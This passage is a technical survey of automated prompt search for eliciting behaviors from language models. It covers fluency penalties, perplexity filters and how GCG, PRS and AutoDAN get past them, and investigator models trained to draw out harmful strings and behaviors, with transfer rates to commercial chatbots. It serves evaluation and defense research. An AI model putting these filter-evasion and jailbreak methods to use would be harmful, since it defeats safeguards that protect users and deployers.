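Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues published in 2024, keeps eight prompts at once and scores each with a different weight λ between 0.1 and 10, so the investigator doesn't have to choose a single weight in advance. At every step, the algorithm makes 32 edited copies of each prompt, then fills each of the eight places with whichever of the 256 copies scores best under that place's λ. The investigator can then choose from a set of prompts that ranges from fluent ones with weak effects to strange ones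 with strong effects.

In one test, the search looked for 12-token prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an openly available model, predict the word "dog" next. The elicitation score was the model's raw score for "dog" minus its raw score for the strongest competitor, so a positive value means that "dog" was the most likely next token. Thompson and colleagues rejected all prompts that contained "dog", because the search otherwise often just repeated the word. They published the perplexity and elicitation score of seven resulting prompts, which is enough to calculate J for any weight. The table shows five of these prompts.

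| Perplexity | Elicitation score | J at λ = 0.1 | J at λ = 1 | J at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | −1.58 | −2.0 | −5.9 | −44.4 |
| 91 | 0.97 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −44.1 |
| 208 | 3.24 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −50.1 |
| 6,718 | 4.57 | 3.7 | −4.2 | −83.6 |
| 18,840 | 4.62 | 3.6 | −5.2 | −93.8 |

A weight of 0.1 selects the prompt with a perplexity of 6,718, a weight of 1 selects the one at 208, and a weight of 10 selects the one at 91. Lowering perplexity from 18,840 to 208 reduces elicitation by 1.4 points, and the much smaller drop from 208 to 91 reduces it by another 2.3.

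A perplexity of 208 isn't extreme for such a short text. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and found a mean surprisal of 3.7, which is a perplexity of about 40. Two standard deviations above that mean is a perplexity of about 365. Yet the prompt with a perplexity of 208 reads "canine not running is shown by 1. >The".

In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues picked random directions in Pythia's activations and searched for prompts that pushed the activations as far as possible in each direction. With no limit on surprisal, the search found prompts that pushed the activations further than the best excerpts from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When prompts had to have a mean surprisal below 6, the excerpts did slightly better. An investigator who wanted fluent inputs for this task could therefore have done as well by scanning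 existing documents.

It is also hard to tell from a single run how much a fluency penalty lowers activation. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the same neuron from different random starting points. Among prompts with a mean surprisal below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 in the worst run to 8.6 in the best.

Two later comparisons of EPO with GCG reached opposite results, largely because only one took fluency into account. Graham and colleagues counted only outputs within a set range of surprisal, and EPO found the stronger prompt for 92% of the features. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared outputs without regard to fluency, and GCG did better on 63%. The GCG result there was the best of six independent searches, whereas much of EPO's search went to more and less fluent variants of the same prompt. The fluency penalty is useful if the investigator would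 discard the strange prompts anyway.

### How a search exploits the penalty

A language model may assign high probability to text that no person would write. Thompson and Sklar (2024) ran into this problem in *FLRT* when they added the target model's mean surprisal on the user's message to their objective as a penalty. The penalty lowered perplexity as intended, but the search found nonsense with a perplexity of 17.6 under the target model, Llama-2-7B, which ordinary prose could also have.

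The search also repeated single tokens or short sequences many times. Once a token has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again, so each new copy has low surprisal.

Repetition can also hide strange tokens because the penalty uses mean surprisal. Suppose only five tokens in a 20-token prompt elicit the behavior, and each has a surprisal of 12. If the other 15 are ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 4, the mean is 6 and the perplexity is about 400. If the other 15 are copies of one token with a surprisal of 0.1, the mean is about 3.1 and the perplexity is about 22. The second prompt therefore gets a much lower penalty, even though it looks much worse to a reader.

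Thompson and Sklar therefore added a separate penalty for repetition:

repetition penalty = (C / M) × Σ (count − 1)^1.5

The sum covers every distinct token in the prompt, count is the number of times the token appears, and M is the prompt's length. A token that appears twice adds 1 to the sum, one that appears five times adds 8, and one that appears ten times adds 27. Thompson and Sklar usually set C to 1.8 times the weight on surprisal. At that setting, the first repetition of a token is worthwhile only if it lowers the prompt's total surprisal by more than 1.8. They acknowledge that the formula penalizes common words such as "the" too heavily, and suggest correcting for how often each token normally occurs.

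A long prompt that starts from random tokens can also become fluent within separate passages but not as a whole. Thompson and Sklar saw passages of English, French and Japanese form within the same prompt, because each edit only made a token fit its neighbors. They avoided this by starting from an empty string, a single token or an existing text.

Other evidence seems more favorable to surprisal as a measure of fluency. Graham and colleagues asked people to rate the fluency of a sample of texts, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with mean surprisal. This is compatible with what Thompson and Sklar found, because a measure can rank a mixed sample of texts correctly and still fail on texts that a search selected for scoring well on it. Graham and colleagues list word repetition among the measure's weaknesses, and they discard outputs with very low surprisal as well as very high surprisal.

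### Scoring fluency with other models

When the target model is the only scorer, the search can use any text that happens to have low perplexity under that model. Thompson and Sklar therefore averaged the surprisal over two or three models, because a nonsensical string is much less likely to have low perplexity under all of them. Averaging probably does little to prevent repetition, since language models in general learn that repeated tokens tend to keep repeating, so it is worth adding a separate repetition penalty.

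There is little evidence for these remedies. Thompson and Sklar don't report a comparison that adds one remedy at a time, and their main experiments with a single target model used neither. The prompts for Llama-2-7B in those experiments had a perplexity of 32.9 but frequently repeated tokens, so they were less fluent than that figure suggests.

A longer run with both remedies and three models produced a prompt with a perplexity between 106 and 124 under each model. Llama-3-8B, which was not used in the search, gave the same prompt a perplexity of 242. Part of the gap may be due to Llama-3's larger vocabulary, which divides a text into fewer tokens, each with more surprisal. But one would also expect a gap if the search had adapted the prompt to the three models that scored it.

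Another option is to score fluency with a model other than the target. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models produced prompts that were easier for people to understand. Their method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, because their gradients have to refer to the same replacements. Thompson and Sklar avoided this restriction by storing the prompt as text, which each model splits in its own way, and by taking replacement tokens from a language model's predictions instead of a gradient.

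Each additional scorer slows the search because it has to process every candidate. The fluency requirement also adds steps. Thompson and Sklar report that their searches normally succeeded at elicitation long before they ended, and that fluency kept improving for many steps afterwards. They also say that a stronger fluency penalty weakens elicitation, but they give no figures for this trade-off. An investigator who can't run several scorers during the search can still check the finished prompts with a model that the search never used, which can reveal exploitation but won't prevent it.

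### Does a penalty help the search?

A fluency penalty might improve elicitation by keeping the search from getting stuck. Strange prompts may form many small peaks in the score, where every single-token edit lowers the score even though much better prompts exist elsewhere. A penalty could smooth out these peaks and guide the search toward better prompts. FluentPrompt's higher accuracy is consistent with this explanation.

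Cardoso and colleagues tested the smoothing hypothesis on features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activations down into parts that each respond to one recognizable pattern. They chose 50 features, most of them difficult for GCG to activate, and ran GCG with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher values of λ led to weaker activation across the whole set, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

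FluentPrompt's results don't necessarily conflict with this. Its best weight was equivalent to a λ of about 0.03, a tenth of the lowest value Cardoso and colleagues tested, although the scores are on different scales. The tasks also differ. A FluentPrompt prompt has to work on reviews it was not optimized for, so a penalty may help by keeping the search from overfitting the training examples. A feature's activation depends only on the prompt itself, so there are no training examples to overfit.

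Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, applies the penalty late. The weight at step t is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s × (t − t_mid)))

where t_mid is the step at which the weight rises fastest and s controls how sudden the rise is. Their experiments used a λ_max of 3 over 25 steps. To illustrate the shape with invented settings, let t_mid be 15 and s be 0.5. The weight is then about 0.02 at step 5, 1.5 at step 15 and nearly 3 at step 25. Early on, the search can pursue strong activation almost without restriction, and the penalty makes the prompts more fluent once the search has found promising ones. The user can also set a surprisal level below which no penalty applies. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the strongest activation, regardless of its fluency.

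ADAPT found a stronger prompt than GCG for 70% of 486 features. Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether its prompts were easier for people to understand, comparing ordinary GCG, GCG with λ = 1 and ADAPT on 60 features. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, saw an explanation of each feature, real texts that activated it, and one prompt from each method in random order. They rated each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the real texts). Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

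GCG's prompts received similar ratings with and without the penalty, while ADAPT's were rated significantly higher. Among the GCG prompts found without the penalty, those with stronger activation tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645), so a search that found what the feature responds to tended to produce an understandable prompt.

The comparison doesn't show that ADAPT did better because it applies the penalty late. ADAPT also starts from text it builds with the model's own predictions, takes half of its edits from those predictions, and keeps separate groups of prompts so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. Cardoso and colleagues did not test the schedule on its own. They note that their experiment with constant weights provides little evidence about a penalty that stays low for most of the search. The result for λ = 1 is also specific to the scale of these features.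 Activations differ widely in size and tend to be larger in late layers, so the same weight can be a strong penalty for one feature and a weak one for another.

The ratings also measure only whether a reader can recognize the pattern. For example, one of ADAPT's prompts for a pair of features contains the word "magnetism" among fragments of other words. That is enough to show that one of the features concerns magnets, but a user is unlikely to send such a prompt.

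The starting text may matter as much as the penalty. In a separate test, Cardoso and colleagues started GCG from a prompt written by a language model and from a string of random tokens, and the written prompt led to stronger activation in 62% of cases. Melamed and colleagues found that GCG came closer to the original's effect on 90% of the instructions when it started from GPT-4's guess instead of arbitrary tokens. By contrast, the penalties these researchers tested weakened elicitation.

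## Perplexity limits and how they are set

A fluency penalty lets a search accept stranger text in exchange for stronger elicitation. A perplexity limit rules out every prompt above a threshold τ, whatever it elicits, and has no effect on the prompts below it. The search then has to solve this problem:

maximize E(x) subject to perplexity(x) ≤ τ

EPO found five prompts for the word "dog". A perplexity limit of 365 selects the one with a perplexity of 208, and so does a penalty weight of 1. If every elicitation score were ten times as large, the same limit would still select that prompt, but the penalty weight would need adjusting.

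A perplexity limit τ fixes which prompts count, so researchers can use it to compare searches over the same set of prompts. A shared penalty weight doesn't ensure this. Two searches with the same weight may end at perplexities of 100 and 10,000, and the second may succeed more often only because its prompts are stranger. But a limit doesn't reward perplexities far below τ. If both are within the limit, a prompt with a perplexity of 364 counts as much as one with a perplexity of 20, so searches tend to finish just under τ.

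### The first perplexity filters

Perplexity limits for prompts began as a defense. Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejects a prompt if its perplexity under the target model exceeds a threshold. One version averages over the whole prompt, while the other splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and rejects it if any chunk exceeds the threshold. On five models, both versions stopped nearly every GCG prompt.

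The filters also rejected ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. On average, the whole-prompt version rejected 6% of them and the chunked version 9%, though the chunked version's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting one in ten harmless queries untenable for a real service.

They then added a perplexity term to GCG's objective. At a weight of 0.1, its prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the chunked one. At higher weights, the attack no longer worked. They suggested that evading such a filter could be hard, at least with the optimizers of the time.

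Later studies agree that the filter works on unconstrained GCG strings. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared 128 GCG-style strings with real queries from WildChat and found that perplexity under a small model separated them almost perfectly. However, *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports that the filter is largely ineffective against AutoDAN, which evolves readable text. In Google's tests, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter likewise worked very well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones.

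### What an average hides

Suppose a prompt has thirty ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 each, followed by ten odd ones with a surprisal of 10 each. The mean surprisal is 4.75, so the perplexity is about 116. With a hundred ordinary tokens before the same ten odd ones, the mean falls to 3.64 and the perplexity to about 38. A limit of 100 would reject the short prompt and accept the long one, although both contain the same odd passage.

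| Prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity in any ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary tokens | 20 | 20 |
| 30 ordinary, 10 odd | 116 | 22,026 |
| 100 ordinary, 10 odd | 38 | 22,026 |

Fixed chunks only partly solve this. If the odd passage starts in the middle of a chunk, five of its tokens fall into each of two chunks, and the perplexity of each is only about 665. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, therefore move the window along the prompt one token at a time and keep the highest value:

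MaxPPL = the largest value of exp(mean surprisal) over all windows of W tokens

They use a window of ten tokens. They also point out that AutoDAN's low average perplexity is expected, because most of each prompt is a long, fluent template, which lowers the average.

A shorter window can detect shorter stretches of odd text, but it also raises the effect of a single unusual word. One token with a surprisal of 12 among ordinary ones gives a 40-token prompt a perplexity of about 25. The perplexity rises to about 49 in a ten-token window and about 121 in a five-token window. A customer's surname could produce such a token, so an investigator who shortens the window also needs to raise the threshold.

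### Choosing the scorer and the threshold

A perplexity limit depends on the model that computes the perplexity. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) measured the perplexity of 5,000 real English requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M under four models and set each model's limit at the 90th percentile, so that nine in ten requests would pass. The limits were 245 for Mistral-7B, 304 for Llama-3-70B, 378 for Llama-3-8B and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B. A prompt with a perplexity of 400 under both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B would pass the Qwen limit but fail the Mistral one.

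Part of this spread probably comes from the tokenizers, which split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) avoids this by using perplexity per character.

Some researchers set the limit at a round number. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats prompts with a perplexity below 150 as linguistically natural. All four limits in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* are higher, so a limit of 150 would reject more than a tenth of real requests if any of that paper's models measured the perplexity.

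Others set the limit at the highest perplexity in a reference set, so a single outlier can determine it and adding samples can only raise it. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the lowest threshold that rejects none of the original samples. AdvBench consists of short, tidy sentences, which may be why a limit that accepts all of them rejected so many AlpacaEval instructions.

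A limit can also be based on the attacks. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation of a filter for deployed chatbots, gives a default limit of 1,845.65 for the beginning and end of a message, measured with a version of GPT-2. This is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts, so the filter catches 49 of them. It wrongly flags 0.04% of the harmless prompts in NVIDIA's test set. This limit works for blocking GCG, but an investigator who adopted it would accept prompts only slightly more fluent than GCG strings.

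For behavior elicitation, the most useful way to set the threshold τ is to choose what share of real user prompts it may reject. The investigator scores a sample of real prompts and sets τ so that, say, 1% of the scores lie above it. Readers can then check the claim that a prompt is more predictable than the strangest 1% of what users send, which they can't do with the claim that its perplexity is 300.

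The sample used to set a perplexity limit has to be large enough to estimate the rejection rate reliably. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* calibrates its filter on 735 real prompts from OASST1, a public collection, so a 1% threshold depends on the seven prompts with the highest perplexity. Mura and colleagues allow 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts to fail, which is only three prompts, so the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. Their prompts also come from Alpaca, UltraChat and OpenOrca, and language models wrote much of the first two, so the rate may not hold for real users.

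A threshold can flag different shares of two collections of prompts, even when both come from real users. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several harm detectors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat messages. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. When the thresholds were instead set to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages, they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat ones. These detectors score harm rather than perplexity, but the calibration works the same way, and I see no reason to expect perplexity to be more stable.

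Public logs also contain text that no user typed. In that LMSYS sample, 28% of the messages contain placeholders where the publishers removed personal details, and these may raise the perplexity that a scoring model assigns. A developer with access to the service's own traffic can avoid both problems by calibrating on it.

### One limit for five searches

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used a limit to compare five methods of getting harmful answers from chat models. Their scorer is a bigram model, which looks only at the preceding token, like the small model built from Berkeley restaurant requests. It estimates the probability of token b after token a from counts:

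P(b | a) = count(a followed by b) / count(a)

The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. Boreiko and colleagues add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero.

They give several reasons for preferring counts to a neural scorer. The same scorer serves for every target model, so a limit means the same thing in each test. An investigator can look up which pair of tokens made a prompt fail. An optimizer has no neural network quirks to exploit, although it can exploit the fact that the method scores only two tokens at a time. A table lookup also takes almost no time, which matters when a search checks many thousands of candidates. NVIDIA measured an average of 115 milliseconds per message for its GPT-2 filter on a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

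Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, the threshold that 99.9% of ten million eight-token windows from held-out text passed. None of 95 GCG strings from earlier work passed it. Counts of sequences of three or more tokens separated ordinary text from GCG strings less well, because many ordinary sequences of that length never occur in the collection. The limit also accepted 99.9% of the complete prompts in Alpaca, but those are short and machine-written. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 125 non-overlapping windows, and if each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, about 12% of such prompts would fail.

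Every method was run on 300 harmful requests and ten models, once without the perplexity limit and once in a version that considers only prompts within the limit. The unrestricted prompts were also checked to see how many met the limit anyway. The table gives the average share of requests for which each method succeeded.

| Method | No limit | Limit applied after the search | Limit applied during the search |
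|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random token swaps within a template) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (evolves readable text) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (adds tokens the target finds likely) | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(For GCG with the limit applied afterwards, the paper prints an average of 0.09, but that is the sum of the ten values.)

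PRS looks useless in the middle column, and AutoDAN looks best, because nothing in those runs made PRS avoid rare pairs of tokens. When it had to avoid them, PRS lost only 7 points on average and remained far ahead of the methods designed to write fluent text. An investigator has to apply the limit during the search to find out whether a permitted prompt exists, because filtering afterwards mostly measures what kind of text the search tends to produce.

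These results show that token-by-token searches can succeed under perplexity limits, contrary to earlier hopes. Boreiko and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed to get past such filters because they were too weak, and that these failures created a "false sense of security".

The comparison applies the same limit to every method but does not equalize compute. Each method kept its own stopping rule, and Boreiko and colleagues report the number of operations each used. On the first 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the median compute used by PRS rose by half under the bigram limit, while its success rate fell from 90% to 62%. With a limit on Llama-2's own windowed perplexity, the success rate was also 62%, but the search used about 4.5 times as much compute as under the bigram limit.

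All five methods faced the same limit, which was loose. It was above even 32,000, the perplexity of guessing at random among the tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. Prompts from the restricted PRS search came close to the limit, with a median bigram perplexity of 36,045. Their windowed perplexity under Llama-2 was 56,338, and the published example is a jumble of mostly common words. The study therefore shows which search finds the most successes among texts without very rare bigrams, though much of that text is gibberish.

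When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the perplexity limit so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, the success rate of PRS on Llama-2-7B fell to about 25% at best. A success rate under a perplexity limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how much ordinary text the limit accepts.

### Real messages above the limit

A spelling mistake can raise a sentence's perplexity more than reversing its meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Such mistakes are common. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of the questions that users typed freely, and 11% were lists of keywords instead of sentences.

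*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity. NVIDIA expects its filter to raise significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

Boreiko and colleagues measured the effect of language by translating their 300 requests. Their limit rejected one of the English originals, or 0.3%. It rejected none of the requests in Chinese or Korean, but 26% in Spanish, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. They describe these rates as relatively low, but they are high for a limit meant to pass 99.9% of natural text. In Chinese, the limit may pass even nonsense, because Llama-2's tokenizer has few Chinese tokens and builds many characters from smaller pieces, which may follow one another very predictably.

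No scoring model, however good, can predict a random order number. Six random digits have a total surprisal of at least 13.8 nats on average under any model. If the tokenizer treats each digit as a token, that is 2.3 nats per token, which is too low to cause a problem. If it groups digits in threes, it is 6.9 nats per token, and a short window around the number may exceed the limit. The same applies to the identifiers and the less predictable parts of timestamps in messages from other software.

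More context can make the rest of such a message less surprising. To detect attacks in computer logs, *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) computes the perplexity of each entry given earlier entries, so a recurring format should become easy to predict. An investigator could likewise show the scoring model a few real messages from the service before it scores a candidate. This would make the layout less surprising, but not the random digits.

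A perplexity limit that rejects few messages overall can still reject a large share of one kind of message. Suppose that 5% of the furniture shop's messages contain an order number and that a limit rejects 1% of all messages. If every rejected message contains an order number, the limit excludes a fifth of the messages that have one. A search with this limit might miss a failure that occurs mainly when customers quote their order numbers.

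### Unlikely text below the limit

Text written by a language model usually passes a perplexity limit because it is easy for language models to predict. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared real passages from a question-answering collection with machine-written passages meant to disrupt a system that retrieves documents. Under Llama-2-7B, the real passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), and the machine-written ones had a mean of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). An upper limit on that collection would reject real passages before machine-written ones.

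However, machine-written prompts don't always pass a perplexity limit. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, a language model wrote the candidate prompts for a search, and only a third of the successful ones passed a limit that accepted 99% of real prompts. Selecting prompts for what they elicit can apparently favor odd text even when a language model writes all the candidates.

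Some text that no ordinary user would type has low perplexity because only a few tokens can plausibly come next. If each digit is a token, a message in binary has only two options for the next token, so a model that recognizes the pattern can have a perplexity of 2 or less on it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including binary, reversed text and a simple letter-shifting cipher. Perplexity alone didn't clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals, but the average number of characters per token did so with over 99% accuracy, because tokenizers split unfamiliar strings into short pieces. They also split Chinese and Arabic into short pieces, so the method needs a second tokenizer to avoid mistaking those languages for encoded text.

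A lower limit on perplexity could exclude text that is too predictable. NVIDIA offers a related check, which divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags high values, since many handwritten attacks are long and fluent. At the default setting it catches 31% of the attacks in NVIDIA's test set and wrongly flags 7.4% of the harmless prompts, many of which resemble system prompts. For the furniture shop, a lower limit would probably exclude the courier's automatic notices, because they follow a fixed template.

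## Training a prompt generator to stay close to real text

Penalties and limits act on a prompt after the search has proposed it. An investigator model is a language model, so it can propose ordinary text from the start. Li and colleagues found that pretraining alone pushes its prompts toward fluent text. Fine-tuning on real prompts then brings them closer to what users send, and a term in the training objective can keep the model close to a reference model while it learns which prompts elicit the behavior from the target.

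### Predicting the prompt from the response

Li and colleagues begin by taking prompts from a collection, having the target model answer each one, and fine-tuning the investigator to predict the prompt from the answer. Finding a prompt that produces a given answer is a hard search problem, but answering a prompt takes only one run of the model, so this method produces training pairs without the search.

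Li and colleagues took the prompts for the harmful-content tests from WildChat. They used the first user message of each conversation, kept those with 128 to 1,024 characters, and removed near-duplicates because a few users had sent many similar prompts. This left 110,163 prompts for Llama-3.1 8B to answer.

Given a response, an investigator that learned this task perfectly would propose each WildChat prompt as often as that prompt was the source of the response in the data. This is close to what a developer wants to know, but the filtered collection differs from the deployment distribution. The minimum length excludes the furniture shop's 61-character message about the wrong screws. Removing near-duplicates also discards most of the information about how often users make each kind of request.

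Fine-tuning alone elicits many of the target behaviors when fairly ordinary prompts can produce them. The table gives the share of targets for which the investigator succeeded with 25 candidate prompts, before and after further training for elicitation.

| Target | Fine-tuning only | With elicitation training |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Signs of personality disorders | 75.5% | 80.6% |
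| Harmful behaviors | 42% | 98% |
| Exact harmful strings | 2.6% | 98.8% |

The misconceptions come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Some prompts for them look like ordinary questions, such as one about how matadors provoke a bull. Another, for the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, is first-person vampire fiction. The target continued the story, which counted as a hallucination. The prompt was fluent, but the reply is weak evidence of whether the model would give a false answer to someone who asked about vampires.

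WildChat users rarely send prompts that make a model produce an exact harmful string, such as a particular threat, so the investigator has almost no examples to learn from. Nearly all of its success on these targets comes from the later training, which also makes its prompts less like real ones.

### The objective and the posterior

For a target response y, Li and colleagues train the investigator p_θ(x | y) to maximize

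L = E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, p_m)

where p_m is the target model and the average runs over the investigator's prompts x. The first term is the elicitation reward. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, E[−log p_θ(x | y)], which is high when it spreads its probability over many prompts. The third is their cross-entropy, E[−log p_m(x)], or the average total surprisal of a prompt under the target model. It does the same job as a fluency penalty in a token search.

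All three terms are averages over the same prompts, so they combine into one:

L = E[log p_m(y | x) + β₂ log p_m(x) − β₁ log p_θ(x | y)]

If both weights are 1, the first two terms add up to log p_m(x, y), the joint log probability of prompt and response. By Bayes' rule, this equals log p_m(x | y) + log p_m(y), and therefore

L = log p_m(y) − KL(p_θ(x | y) ‖ p_m(x | y))

The investigator does not affect log p_m(y), so L is largest when the Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero. The investigator then matches p_m(x | y), the posterior distribution over prompts given the response. (Li and colleagues write that the objective is "minimized" there, but they maximize it.) If the target model wrote both the prompts and the responses, an investigator at this optimum would propose each prompt as often as it occurred among the prompts followed by y.

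For other weights, the same steps give a best distribution proportional to

[p_m(y | x) × p_m(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁)

Suppose that only two prompts can lead to a certain reply. An ordinary question has a probability of 10^-8 and leads to the reply once in 1,000 attempts. A contrived instruction has a probability of 10^-12 and works half the time. The best investigator would then divide its output as follows:

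| β₁ | β₂ | Ordinary question | Contrived instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The last row uses the weights from Li and colleagues' experiment with passages of web text. The posterior is a special case of their objective, but the weights they chose favor effective prompts much more strongly than the posterior does. Even the exact posterior would use the target model's probability for a text, which differs from how often users send that text.

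*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) also draws prompts from a distribution conditioned on the target response, but its generator is a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before a given passage as well as after it. The paper derives a lower bound on the chance that at least one of N independent prompts reaches a chosen reward. For example, if a tenth of the generator's prompts reach it, 25 prompts will include at least one success 93% of the time.

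### What the reference model holds back

To train for elicitation, Li and colleagues sample several prompts for each response and compare them in pairs. The prompt that makes the response more probable wins. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser and measures both against a reference model. This approximately maximizes

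elicitation reward − β × KL(investigator ‖ reference)

The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so if the reference is p_m, this is the earlier objective with β₁ = β₂ = β.

A divergence penalty strongly discourages gibberish, but it does little to discourage fluent prompts of a rare kind. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's outputs are requests to repeat something. An investigator that wrote only such requests, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, would have a divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. If these requests raised the average probability of each token in a 20-token target string from 1% to 99%, the elicitation reward would increase by about 92. Even with β = 1, that gain would be about ten times the penalty.

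This may be why some of Li and colleagues' DPO runs settled on prompts that copied the target text. For a passage about the red panda, one investigator wrote an encyclopedia entry that contained most of the passage. The entry would also have passed a perplexity limit.

In the algorithm as printed, each round of DPO uses the current investigator as its reference instead of the original model. If every round reached its optimum, k rounds would give the same result as one round with a weight of β/k on staying close to the original model. For the harmful targets, Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds and kept the one with the best elicitation score, so the effective weight could have been as low as β/15. Runs that went on too long sometimes ended in gibberish, which they attribute to training data with too little variety. They also restricted sampling to the more probable tokens and found that this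 kept unwanted characters out of the prompts.

To make the prompts more varied, they trained more investigators and penalized each one for prompts that earlier ones were likely to write. They show that this amounts to Frank-Wolfe optimization, a standard method that improves an objective in a series of simpler steps. On the web passages, the first investigator mostly copied the target, while later ones wrote a list of facts or a natural opening that led into it.

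On harmful strings, the entropy of the prompts rose from 0.107 for the first investigator to 1.697 for the fourth, and each investigator succeeded on more than 95% of the strings. But the published prompts from the later investigators are harder to read, with misspellings and heavy repetition of a few words. The entropy term rewards new ways of garbling a sentence as much as new ideas, so some of the added variety may be noise.

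### How much the success rates show

The DPO investigator succeeded on 98.8% of 574 harmful strings and 100% of 50 harmful behaviors (98% elsewhere in the paper) against Llama-3.1 8B. It wrote 25 prompts for each target, and the test used the one that made the desired response most probable. The paper lists GCG at 57% and 56%, but Li and colleagues warn that these numbers aren't comparable because they come from attacks on Llama 2 with a different split of the test data.

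The test was easy in some respects, which makes the near-perfect scores less impressive. Llama-3.1 8B wrote the 5,000 training targets by imitating examples drawn from the test set, so the test targets were probably closer to the training data than new behaviors would be. Li and colleagues note that the automated grader for harmful behaviors gives some false positives. Every prompt they print for the harmful strings contains the string itself and an instruction to reply with it, so success there mainly shows that the model will repeat harmful text when told to.

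Several of the prompts for harmful behaviors were just as contrived. Some told the target to play a villain or dictated the first sentence of its answer, and one contained several misspellings and repeated its demands. Misspellings alone don't make a prompt unnatural, since WildChat users make them too, but few people who wanted an answer would write such a message. The prompts were made of English words and were much easier to read than GCG's, but staying close to a reference model did not ensure that they resembled what people write.

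Choosing the best of 25 prompts makes this worse. If 2% of an investigator model's prompts are contrived in a way that works better than everything else, about 40% of sets of 25 will contain at least one, and it will be chosen as the best. The model's prompts can therefore look natural on average even though the ones reported as successes do not.

The method needs moderate hardware, and all the experiments ran on a single machine with eight data-center GPUs. A smaller investigator with 1 billion parameters reached 100% on harmful strings and 84% on harmful behaviors against the same 8-billion-parameter target.

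### Real prompts include attacks

WildChat also includes prompts from people trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An investigator trained on it could learn their methods, so Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with UltraChat, in which a language model wrote all the prompts. They then tested the resulting prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviors on other models, without training the investigator against them.

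| Model under attack | Investigator fine-tuned on WildChat | Investigator fine-tuned on UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (used in training) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, as a system prompt | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, as a user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

Replacing WildChat with UltraChat made no difference on the model used in training, where 15 rounds of DPO could make up for whatever the data lacked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, successes fell from 13 to zero. The most likely explanation is that the investigator had learned tricks from WildChat that users had already found to work on many chatbots. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the UltraChat set is also almost ten times as large and has a different length limit.

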